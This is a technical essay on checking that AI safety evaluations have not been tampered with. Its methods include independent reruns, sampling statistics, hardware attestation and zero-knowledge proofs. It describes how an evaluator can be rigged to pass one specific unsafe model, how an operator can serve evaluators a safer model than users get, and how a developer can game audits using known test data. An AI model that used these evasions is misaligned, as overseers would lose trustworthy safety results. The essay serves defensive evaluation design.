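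The disclosure shows that a leading developer had a model help maintain its own evaluator during a real release, the arrangement that Atinafu and Cohen tested with much smaller models. It is not evidence that Opus 4.6 changed its results. The essay criticises Anthropic for acknowledging the problem without resolving it. The commentator Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, credits the company for publishing this level of detail but calls for independent evaluators with real authority.

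An engineer may have approved a faulty repair, so an approved digest would not show that the evaluator works correctly. Scoring the same stored answers with the old and new evaluators would also help detect such a mistake, although some scores should change because the old version had bugs.

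## Repeating the evaluation independently

In an *independent re-evaluation*, another party repeats the evaluation with its own code, machines and keys, which the first evaluator cannot influence. Rescoring variant B's stored answers helps only if those answers are genuine, which the company can check by sending the prompts to variant B again.

### What must differ between the two runs

If both runs count 14 failures, either variant B is as safe as reported or the same fault affected both counts. Each component that the runs share is another place where such a fault could occur.

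| Component | What can go wrong if both runs share it | How to separate the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Code | An altered scoring function or library miscounts both times | The second team writes its own scoring program from the written rules |
| Data | Both runs use the same easier prompts or edited expected answers | The team fetches the approved prompts from a store that the first evaluator cannot write to |
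| Judge model | Both runs overlook the same harmful answers | The team uses a judge from another developer and its own copy of the instructions |
| Machines | Malware or a leftover file alters both results | The team loads variant B's files on its own servers |
| Keys | An intruder with one key signs both results | The team signs with a key that the first evaluator cannot use |
| Staff | One person alters both runs, or misreads the rules twice | Other people run the second evaluation and report to another manager |

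The candidate's digest, the policy and the definition of a harmful answer have to stay the same, or the results of two runs may differ even if nobody tampered with either. The team can reuse the approved prompts, which lets it compare the runs answer by answer, or use new prompts of the same kind, which lets it find out whether someone trained the model on the approved ones.

The separation helps even when nobody knows where the fault is. Chainguard's build of Trivy contained no malicious code because it never passed through the compromised pipeline.

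### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge model tends to favour answers from models in its own family, meaning those from the same developer and series. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude, Gemini and GPT models as judges. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's answers were, it found that judges were modestly less likely to call their own family's answers unacceptable. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight answers to medical questions, and placed their own family's answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. That average includes the judge's own answers, so it mixes preference for the family with preference for its own answers.

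*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judge models favor their own family, using 9,312 judgments across four model families. No judge graded its own answers. For each family's answers, the researchers compared the support from that family's judge with the support from the other three judges. All four judges favored their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Counting how often each judge preferred its own family would have been misleading, because a family with better answers should win more often. By that count, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased and the Yi judge almost unbiased. The judges were fairly old open models, so the figures may differ for current ones.

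The company should therefore not use a judge from the family that variant B is based on. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models, always drops any judge from the same vendor as the model it is scoring.

A judge from another family can still make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

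effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Using judges from different model families helped only a little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most similar pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. By the same formula, two judges from one family count as 1.39 effective votes, and two from different families count as 1.44. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that even 32 judges provided only about two effective votes on similar questions. People often disagree about these questions, so judges may be more reliable on clearly harmful answers.

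A second judge of ordinary quality would reveal the edit to variant B's scoring function even if it shared some of the first judge's mistakes, because the edit is in the first evaluator's code and the second judge would count far more than 14 failures. Shared mistakes matter when the attack exploits them, for example if variant B phrases harmful answers in a way that many models classify as harmless. They also matter if both runs call the same judge over a network and its provider replaces it. People should therefore read a random sample of the answers that passed both evaluations.

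Scoring by mechanical rules needs less independent repetition than scoring that depends on what an output means. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate prediction software, a second model sorted 70 invalid outputs into five categories. It matched the original program on 40 of the 42 outputs that the program had sorted by a mechanical rule, such as a number out of range, but on only 2 of the 28 that depended on meaning. The paper calls this a check of its written instructions and "not independent verification".

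### A second run on 300 prompts

The second team could repeat a random 300 of the 1,000 prompts and raise an alarm if it counts 12 or more harmful answers. It should find about 27 at variant B's true rate of 9%, compared with about 4.2 at the reported rate of 1.4%.

If the answers are independent and each is harmful with probability p, the chance of an alarm is the binomial sum

P(alarm) = Σ C(300, x) pˣ (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ˣ, for x from 12 to 300

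where C(300, x) is the number of ways to choose x prompts from 300.

| True rate of harmful answers | Expected failures in 300 | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4%, as reported for variant B | 4.2 | 0.12% |
| 2%, the policy's limit | 6 | 1.9% |
| 4% | 12 | 54% |
| 6% | 18 | 95% |
| 9%, variant B's true rate | 27 | 99.97% |

The recheck would miss variant B about once in 3,800 tries and, if the evaluator's report were accurate, would raise a false alarm about once in 800. Even with 100 prompts and an alarm at five failures, the team would catch variant B 95% of the time and raise a false alarm 1.4% of the time.

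Smaller violations are harder to catch. A candidate with a true failure rate of 4% fails twice as often as the policy allows, and the 300-prompt recheck would miss it almost half the time. A recheck on 1,000 prompts that applied the policy's limit of 20 failures would catch it more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who knows the size of the recheck can therefore choose a violation that the recheck will probably miss.

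The team learns more if it draws its 300 prompts from the original 1,000. It can then expect to find about 23 prompts for which the evaluator recorded a harmless answer but variant B gives a harmful one, and engineers can examine those answers individually. The team should draw the prompts only after the evaluator has signed its scores. Otherwise, an attacker who knew the selection could score those 300 honestly and falsify the rest.

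These figures also assume that the second team's judge recognises harmful answers. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared judges of different sizes with a leading model on a Norwegian safety test. The smallest judge rated 44% of the serious failures as minor or acceptable, while two larger ones did so for about 10%. If the second team's judge missed 44% of variant B's harmful answers at random, the expected count would drop from 27 to 15 and the chance of an alarm to about 83%.

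### Random variation and the tolerance

Two runs of an uncompromised evaluation rarely give exactly the same count. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation by running AI agents ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which should in theory make a model repeat itself. This happens because rounding and the way servers group requests can change an answer.

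One of these agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. The binomial formula, which treats every task as an independent draw with that chance of success, gives a standard deviation between runs of 2.1 points, but the observed figure was 1.5. A lower figure is expected when every run uses the same tasks, because an agent solves some of them in every run and others in none. The formula therefore probably overstates the random variation in the answers when the original prompts are rechecked, but it leaves out changes that affect many answers at once, such as a new version of the judge or different server software.

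Scores on small test sets vary more between repeated runs. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a group of Arabic language models, reports running each model three times on every benchmark and changing only the random seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The least stable benchmark had 100 questions, and its scores had a standard deviation of up to 4.2 points.

The company can set its tolerance from measurements of this kind:

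1. Run the honest evaluation about ten times on a model whose result nobody disputes, such as the one now in service.
2. Measure how much the number of failures varies. If it varies more than the binomial formula predicts, use the measured variation.
3. Choose the alarm level from the number of false alarms that the company can afford to investigate. If it rechecks 100 sound candidates a year, an alarm at 12 would produce about two false alarms if all of them were exactly at the 2% limit, and about one in eight years if all were at 1.4%.
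4. Fix the alarm level, the method for drawing prompts and the number of runs before the recheck starts.

Two tools for checking models hosted by other companies use parts of this procedure. *KBF* (2026) treats a service as genuine only if its answers differ from the reference model's by no more than the reference model's answers differ from each other. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) fixes its prompts, categories and number of repetitions before collecting data. It also applies a stricter standard when it tests several services at once, because more tests produce more false alarms.

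Ten runs is a reasonable starting point. In the Norwegian test, a safe model's score from a single run was typically 8.3 points away from its ten-run average on a 100-point scale. With nine runs, the gap was 0.9 points. That test had only eight scenarios, so an evaluation with 1,000 prompts should need fewer repetitions.

An alarm is a reason to hold the candidate, but it doesn't prove tampering. The team can confirm the alarm with a fresh sample of 300 prompts. If both samples must reach 12 failures, a candidate exactly at the limit sets off a false alarm less than once in 2,000 rechecks, and the team still catches variant B 99.9% of the time. The team has to set this rule beforehand, because if it keeps drawing samples, it will eventually get one that agrees with the evaluator.

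### How often to recheck

Rechecking every release may cost too much, so a company might choose some at random. Let r be the share of releases it rechecks and b the chance that a recheck exposes a false pass. The company catches a particular false pass only if it picks that release and the recheck works, which has probability rb. The false pass escapes with probability 1 − rb. If the picks and the rechecks are independent, the chance that k false passes all escape is

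(1 − rb)ᵏ

The table uses b = 0.95, which is the power of the 300-prompt recheck against a candidate with a true rate of 6%.

| Share of releases rechecked | One false pass escapes | Five false passes all escape | Average number released before the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81% | 35% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 53% | 4% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 5% | Less than 0.0001% | 0.05 |

Rechecking one release in five will probably reveal an evaluator that keeps passing bad candidates, but it gives little protection against an attacker who needs only one bad candidate to pass. If variant B were the only false pass, it would have about a four in five chance of reaching users.

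Mukhopadhyay and Nalla give a similar formula, (1 − ρ)ⁿ, for an undeclared dependency that affects n releases when the company re-executes a share ρ of its reused checks. Their version assumes that every re-execution reveals the problem (b = 1).

Both formulas are too optimistic if one fault can disable all the rechecks. If there is a 5% chance that the attacker also controls the second evaluator, the chance that every false pass escapes is at least 5%, however many releases the company rechecks. Once the sampling rate is fairly high, independence between the evaluators therefore matters more than the rate. The company should also choose which releases to recheck after the evaluator has signed, so that the attacker can't predict the choice.

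The company should recheck a release every time if a single false pass could do serious harm or if the evaluator is more likely than usual to be wrong. This includes:

- a release that it cannot take back, such as published model weights
- a model that gets new tools, a new group of users or a riskier use
- the first release after a change to the evaluator, its judge, its data or the policy
- a candidate from an agent that could write to the evaluator's files
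- a release that went through on an exception, or whose score improved much more than usual.

Random rechecks are better suited to frequent small updates that the company can reverse.

### Simulated re-execution in the DVC projects

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla estimated how well random rechecks would have worked in their 714 public pipelines. Without running the code again, they went through each project's history in order and, whenever DVC would have reused a result, simulated a re-execution with a fixed probability. A simulated re-execution could expose a stale result. They repeated each simulation 200 times.

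They tried two responses to an exposed problem: declaring the one dependency the project had missed, or switching the project to a tool that finds imported code automatically. The table shows how much each response reduced the number of commits with stale results when the projects re-executed 10% of reused stages.

| Response | If every stale input changes the output | If only 35% do, as in the manual audit |
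|---|---|---|
| Declare the missing dependency | 22% | 12% |
| Switch to automatic declarations after the first exposure | 55% | 41% |

Adding one dependency at a time did little because developers kept creating new files that they also failed to declare. Declaring dependencies automatically from the start would have removed 87% of the affected commits, so random re-execution works better as a warning than as a repair. It was also an incomplete warning, since at the 10% rate only 46% of the affected projects had at least one exposure in their whole history.

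A company that catches variant B should likewise look for the cause instead of just correcting one score. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also recommend comparing outputs rather than inputs, since most of the undeclared changes they examined were harmless. An evaluation team would compare the two runs' scores before investigating every difference in their software.

### Known-bad test candidates

Giving the evaluator a model that should fail is a test that takes less work than repeating the evaluation. If the evaluator passes the model, something is wrong.

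Gautam and colleagues used this method to test their safety evaluation. They paired models of three sizes with "abliterated" copies, altered to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests, and scored every model ten times. With their largest local model as judge and questioner, a randomly chosen run of the original outscored a randomly chosen run of its abliterated copy 98% to 100% of the time, depending on model size. With other reliable combinations of judge and questioner, the original outscored the copy at least 89% of the time.

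Deliberate faults can test the evaluation software too. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* inserted five kinds of fault in 675 scenarios. Its audit detected all the faults and raised no false alarms on 330 legitimate variants. It identified the altered setting in 98.2% of cases, just short of the 99% target the researchers had set in advance. They chose the faults themselves, so the detection rate may not extend to other kinds of fault.

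These tests work well against accidents and crude tampering, but a selective compromise defeats them. Thompson's compiler inserted its back door only when it recognised the login program. An attacker could likewise make the scoring function lenient only when the candidate's digest is variant B's. The evaluator would then correctly fail every known-bad model, since each has a different digest, but still pass variant B. Giving the known-bad model an ordinary name does not help against this attack.

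The company could hide the digest from the evaluator and let an outside observer add it to the record afterwards. But the evaluator might still recognise variant B by its answers. *SLICE* (2026) identifies models by prompting them for random output, which each model skews in its own way. In its example with two Qwen models, each model's most frequent reply was one the other almost never gave.

Mixing known-bad answers into variant B's results would be harder to evade. Suppose the observer collects the 1,000 answers and adds 20 that people have already judged harmful. The altered function counts only 14 of every 90 harmful answers, so it would flag about three of the 20. An unaltered function should flag nearly all of them. The added answers need to resemble variant B's style, or the attacker could recognise them and score them correctly. This test checks only the scoring, so it would not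 reveal that another model had produced the original 1,000 answers.

### Whether users get the model that passed

A second run can give accurate results for a model other than the one it was meant to test. If the evaluators reach variant B through a web service, the operator could make the two runs agree by sending the evaluators' requests to a safer model and everyone else's to variant B.

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) separate the question of which system a safety claim refers to from the question of whether that system is safe. An identifier, such as a model name, refers to a configuration: the weights, system prompt, safety filters, settings and serving software. They call the identifier *stable* in a given context if it refers to the same configuration for every user and at every time the context covers. A safety claim is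 *bound* if its identifier is stable wherever people intend to rely on the claim. An unbound claim may have been true of the system tested, but nobody can later work out which system that was.

A digest is a stable identifier for variant B's files, though not for the system prompt and filters around them. Hosted models are harder to identify. OpenAI returned some answers with a system fingerprint, a field it described as identifying the configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values for six model names between March and May 2026. They sent the same prompt from the same account with the same settings, so any variation came from OpenAI's side.

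| Model | Date in the name | Share of answers with the most common fingerprint | Number of different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 19% | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 10% | 129 |
| GPT-4o | 20 November 2024 | 15% | 77 |
| GPT-4o | None | 10% | 137 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 8% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 7% | 223 |

Even model names with dates, which many researchers treat as fixed versions, had dozens of fingerprints. An auditor therefore cannot use this field to confirm that a model is the one that passed the evaluation. The survey does not show that the models' behaviour changed. OpenAI has not published exactly what the field depends on, and a new value might reflect only different hardware. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated.

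Ristea and Mavroudis propose two replacements. The operator can run the model on hardware that reports which software it loaded, or outsiders can send test prompts and compare the answers with earlier ones. Test prompts don't need the operator's cooperation, but their results are only probable. They can also fail if the operator recognises them and adjusts the new system to answer them as before. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore suggest using a public set of prompts that anyone can rerun and a private set that changes over time. If answers to the private prompts change while answers to the public ones stay the same, the operator may have adapted to the public set. The private prompts should come from ordinary accounts and look like normal use.

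An operator might also replace the model for only some requests. Suppose it sends 5% of requests to another model, and one reply is enough to tell the two models apart, as it nearly was for the pair in *SLICE*. The chance that at least one of 60 test prompts reaches the other model is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Detecting a replacement whose answers are more similar would take many more prompts.

If the company runs its own servers, the second team can take the simpler approach of loading the files itself and comparing their digest with that of the files on the production servers. The team should also compare the system prompt and filters, and then send some of the 300 prompts through the public service as an ordinary user.

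### Internal teams, outside evaluators and regulators

A second team inside the company can get the weights, prompts and logs immediately, so it can recheck a candidate model before release. It is also the least independent choice, because the same administrator may control both teams' machines, and both teams may answer to an executive who wants the release to go ahead. The company can reduce these risks by giving the second team its own accounts and keys and the authority to hold a release.

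Outside evaluators have their own staff and machines, but often have less access to the model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a common arrangement in which an auditor tests a model through a special connection before release, but cannot later confirm that the public gets the same model. The developer may also choose and pay the evaluator. Cost also limits outside evaluators, although *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the developer runs the full evaluation and the auditor checks only a small part of it.

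Regulators can demand access that a developer might refuse to anyone else. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, gives two grounds for an evaluation. The Commission's AI Office may test whether a provider meets its obligations if the information the office has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

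The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. The Commission can request the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It could then load variant B's files on separate machines and compare them with the production files.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. This keeps the provider from learning the test prompts and preparing the model for them. But the provider's logs will then not show what happened, so the Commission's evaluators need to keep their own complete record.

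Before appointing an outside expert under the regulation, the Commission considers the expert's independence, including whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider and whether the two had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. A company that hires an evaluator voluntarily could use the same criteria, although its own contract with the evaluator would count against the evaluator's independence.

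| | Second internal team | Outside evaluator | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything, without delay | Whatever the contract allows | Up to the level of the provider's own employees, by formal decision |
| Independence | Weak, because both teams have the same management | Stronger, but the developer often chooses and pays | Strongest, with a formal test for appointed experts |
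| Timing | Before any release | Before major releases, if the developer agrees | When one of the legal grounds applies |
| Power to stop a release | Only if the company grants it | Only if the contract grants it | Can block a model from the market in urgent cases |

The Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings only if it has preliminary evidence of an infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious harm. Companies do not need its approval for each release. Its powers cover providers of general-purpose models, so they may not extend to a company that fine-tunes such a model for its own product, as in the example. For variant B, the realistic choice is to have an internal team repeat the evaluation for every high-risk release and an outside evaluator repeat a random sample of that team's work.

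## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof of an evaluation

Repeating an evaluation requires the model's weights, which a company may refuse to give an outsider. If the company runs the model for the outsider, the outsider has to trust the company's servers. Two techniques can show, without repeating the evaluation, that a stated evaluator ran on a stated model. One uses a processor that reports which code it loaded, and the other uses a mathematical proof that the result follows from the weights and the prompts.

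### An evaluation inside a trusted execution environment

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor. The processor encrypts the area's memory so that the operating system and the machine's administrator cannot read it. The TEE can also produce a *remote attestation*, which is a report of the code it loaded, signed with a hardware key.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used a TEE to evaluate a model without showing the weights to the auditor or the test data to the developer:

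1. The machine starts the TEE from a public software image. A security chip computes digests of the firmware and the image, and signs them with a key that never leaves the chip.
2. The TEE creates a new encryption key and includes the public half in the attestation. The developer and the auditor check the hardware vendor's signature and compare the digests with those of the image they expect.
3. The developer encrypts the model for the TEE, and the auditor encrypts the test data and scoring code.
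4. The image decrypts these files, computes their digests, and runs the scoring code in a sandbox, which keeps it away from the rest of the TEE.
5. A second attestation ties the result to the digests of the model, code and data. The TEE publishes it in a transparency log and shuts down.

The gate has to compare these digests with the approved ones, because an attestation for unapproved code is also valid. For variant B, this comparison exposes the altered scoring function. The evaluator in the original pipeline could copy the approved digest into its own statement, but in the TEE the public image computes the digest and the scoring code cannot change it.

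The chip measures only the firmware and the image, so the other digests are correct only if the image computes them correctly. The design therefore requires publishing the image and its build scripts so that anyone can rebuild and inspect the image.

After release, the design uses another TEE that loads the model only if its digest matches the one in the published evaluation, then signs each answer together with the evaluation result. Users can check that an answer came from the model that passed.

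*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* applies the method to a scoring rubric as well as a model. When the TEE starts, the processor measures the model, the rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs the model. An outside verifier compares the measurement with a list of approved digests, which the funding agency signed and published when it adopted its policy. If the agency later changed the rubric without updating the list, the comparison would fail. The company could protect variant B's judge model and its instructions in the same way. The paper presents a design but does not measure its speed or cost.

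### Speed and cost of the TEE prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE service, using the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They compressed the model to four bits per weight so that it would fit in memory, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table compares the TEE with ordinary processors and with a graphics processor (GPU) that ran the model at higher precision.

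| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The TEE slowed the model by about 10% compared with the same number of ordinary cores. Most of the delay came from not using a GPU. The paper gives the TEE's running time as 21.7 times the GPU's, but by its own figures this is the ratio for four ordinary cores. The TEE took about 48 times as long as the GPU.

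If variant B were a model of this size and gave 200-token answers to its 1,000 prompts, the evaluation would take about 30 hours and cost $12, compared with 17 minutes and 24 cents on the GPU. A company that releases a model every few weeks could wait 30 hours, but one that evaluates several candidates a day could not. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about fivefold on GPUs with their own TEE support, though they did not test one.

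A gate should require an evaluation of the version that users will get, because a compressed copy may behave differently from the full model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest releasing the full model based on an evaluation of the compressed copy. A TEE can attest that it made the copy from the full model, but not that the two behave the same way.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

Researchers have repeatedly found ways around TEE protections. Schnabl and colleagues mention malicious interrupts and side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as patterns in encrypted memory. They also mention memory aliasing, in which an attacker uses a second address for the same memory to reach data that the processor protects at the first.

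In autumn 2025, academic teams demonstrated attacks that require physical access to the machine. They placed inexpensive devices between the processor and its memory, and in some cases recovered the keys that sign attestations. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

With such a key, an attacker could sign a report that the approved evaluator had counted 14 failures for variant B, even if no TEE had run. The vendor's signature would verify, so the hardware's report could be false just as the evaluator's statement could.

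The risk of a physical attack depends on who has access to the machine. A company that attests its own evaluation in its own data centre could tamper with the hardware, so outsiders should give that attestation less weight than one from a cloud provider with no interest in the result. In the Nitro prototype, users must trust Amazon, which supplies the TEE and also runs the data centre.

Schnabl and colleagues propose running the evaluation on TEEs from several vendors, so each reader can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result harder to produce, but it also makes a leak more likely, since one broken TEE is enough to reveal the weights or the test data.

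### How a proof of a score works

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For variant B, the weights are the secret. The company first publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then has to prove a statement such as "A model whose weights match this commitment answered these 1,000 prompts, and scoring the answers by the approved rules gives 14 failures."

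The proof is useful only if checking it takes less work than running the model. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and a classic shortcut shows how a check can be cheaper. Suppose the company claims that

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), AB = C = (19 22; 43 50)

where a semicolon starts a new row. Instead of multiplying A by B, the verifier picks random numbers, such as r = (3, 5), and multiplies them through each side:

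1. Br = (45, 61), and A(Br) = (167, 379).
2. Cr = (167, 379), which matches.

If the company had claimed 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (167, 384) and the check would fail. For n × n matrices, ordinary multiplication takes about n³ steps and this check takes about 3n². The verifier must pick r after the company has fixed C, because a company that knew r in advance could choose a false C that passes. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate checks based on the same principle.

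*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) turns this idea into a procedure for evaluations. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that a verifier can check without exchanging messages with the prover.

1. A program converts the model into a circuit, which is a fixed list of arithmetic operations, and produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
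2. The developer runs the model on the test data in the usual way.
3. For each test item, the developer proves that the output came from weights with a particular hash.
4. The developer publishes all the proofs and outputs, or makes one further proof that reveals only the score.

Either form would expose variant B's false count. If the outputs were published, anyone could apply the approved rules to them and count about 90 failures. If only the score were published, the scoring rules would be part of the circuit, so a proof made with altered rules would not verify under the approved key.

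South and colleagues also let a user who receives a suspicious answer demand a proof that it came from weights with the same hash. The developer can answer users immediately and make proofs only when challenged.

### Model sizes and proving times

The 2024 demonstrations covered small image classifiers, simple statistical models and a small language model, which needed a separate proof for every token it generated. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model layer by layer, reports that the toolkit from the 2024 work could not handle layers wider than 512 numbers on a machine with 64 GB of memory. That limit rules out even the smallest GPT-2 model, which has a width of 768.

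Proofs now cover much larger models. The table shows three systems, which ran on different hardware.

| System | Model | Text covered | Time to make the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One inference | 388 s | 183 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s on average, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB |

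The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the others from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. FlashProve is Anthropic's system. Its model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the work. Older models can still be slow on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large with only 16 tokens, on 32 processor threads.

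These results supersede the grant-evaluation paper's April 2026 claim that such proofs are computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. If variant B had 32 billion parameters and each of its 1,000 conversations filled 4,096 tokens, generating the proofs would take about 26 hours on one GPU and cost about $64. The proofs would take up about 130 GiB, and checking them on a single processor core would take more than five hours.

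The company also has to commit to the weights of every new candidate. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a developer trained a model, this step takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or over an hour for a model with 32 billion.

The systems also differ in what they prove. Sable covers the whole reply, including random sampling, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, and intends the system for open models. An auditor could rerun an open model instead, though a proof lets someone without a GPU check the result. FlashProve hides the weights, but according to Solberg its default proof checks only one token. An evaluation that scores full answers would need its optional mode, which checks every token against a looser standard.

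Proof systems work with whole numbers, but models normally run on rounded decimals whose last digits can vary between machines. Sable therefore replaces the model with a whole-number version. On a sample of Wikipedia text, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. Solberg tested whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models, which scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. A company that proves a score for the whole-number version should also release that version. Otherwise, it has evaluated a slightly different model from the one it releases. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the replacement by proving that each step of the ordinary model stayed within set rounding limits. A processor can check one of its 8 MiB proofs in about 10 milliseconds.

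*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that gives up some certainty for speed. The developer commits to every intermediate value of a run, then reveals only those along randomly chosen paths through the model. For Llama 2, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds. A developer who cheats in only a few places might pass one check, so the method is better suited to repeated audits than to a single release decision.

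### Which entry points the two methods close

A false pass can enter the pipeline at seven points. The table assumes that the gate compares every digest, commitment and verification key with an approved value.

| Entry point | TEE | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's code | Closed | Closed if the proof includes the scoring, or if someone rescores the proven answers |
| Test data | Closed | Closed |
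| Judge model or threshold | Closed if the judge runs inside a TEE | Closed if the company also proves the judge's work |
| Model under test | Closed | Closed |
| Result file | Closed, because the TEE signs the result before it leaves | Closed, because the score is part of the proven statement |
| Store of earlier results | Closed if the attestation includes a new random number from the gate | Closed if the proof has to answer a new challenge |
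| Gate's policy | Open | Open |

The judge model is the part of an evaluation most likely to go unverified. If the evaluator calls a judge over the network, a trusted execution environment (TEE) can attest only that it received a certain reply. Proving how the judge produced that reply means running a second language model through the proof system, which could double the computation or more.

Neither hardware attestation nor cryptographic proof reveals discarded attempts, so a developer could still publish only the best of several runs. Sable limits this by deriving the model's random choices from a number the client supplies, so a rerun with the same number gives the same answers. An evaluation in a trusted execution environment (TEE) could do the same.

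### A sound proof on known test data

Both methods can certify an accurate score that poorly predicts the model's behaviour after release. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed how a developer can exploit this if it sees the test data before committing to the model. The developer changes only the training data, so it can still prove that it trained the model correctly.

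Their main example is an insurance company that wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. It builds its training data as follows:

1. It includes every audit case with the correct answer.
2. Around each audit case, it adds slightly altered copies, two for each feature, all labelled "deny".
3. It trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, until the tree fits all this data.

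Luck and colleagues prove that the resulting tree approves a claim only if the claim is almost identical to an audit case. It gets every audit case right and denies nearly every other claim.

They apply the idea to four objectives:

- **Accuracy.** In one test, a model scored over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on new cases from the same source.
- **Fairness.** Models treated men and women almost equally on the audit data. On new data, the gap between the groups was close to the maximum.
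- **Privacy.** Differentially private training adds random noise to hide each person's influence on the model. A developer can weaken this protection by copying one person's record many times, and does not need to know any audit data.
- **Statistical similarity.** An auditor might compare the training data with the audit data to detect tampering. Adding more copies of the audit cases makes the two sets look alike, and the forged data passed two common tests.

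The accuracy experiments used decision trees and six public datasets, and the fairness experiments used three. The argument for the privacy attack is theoretical. So far, the attack is weaker on neural networks. On employment data, a network averaged 88.8% on the audit cases and 69.8% on new ones. Luck and colleagues did not test language models.

They also examined nine published certification methods and found six at least partly vulnerable.

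| Finding | Methods | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Confidential-PROFITT, Confidential-DPproof, P2NIA | The developer chooses or supplies the data behind the certificate |
| Vulnerable with public test data | zkCNN, ezDPS, a method for decision trees by Zhang and colleagues | The papers suggest public data or do not require the developer to commit first |
| Resistant | FairProof, OATH, a method by Kang and colleagues | The first two check real users' queries after release; in the third, the developer commits before seeing the test data |

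Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in these papers is not broken. The proofs establish results about a particular dataset, but an auditor usually wants to know how the model will treat new cases.

Their remedy is to change the order of the steps. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then draws new test data at random, and the developer proves the score on that data. Suppose the policy allows an error rate of t. The auditor passes the model if the measured rate on n new cases is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for chance. The probability of passing a model whose true rate is above t + 2δ is then at most

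2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is below 0.1%. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

For variant B's 1,000 prompts, the same formula would guarantee only that the true rate is below about 14%. This limit is loose because the formula covers every possible error rate. When failures are rare, the binomial calculation used for repeat runs gives a much tighter limit.

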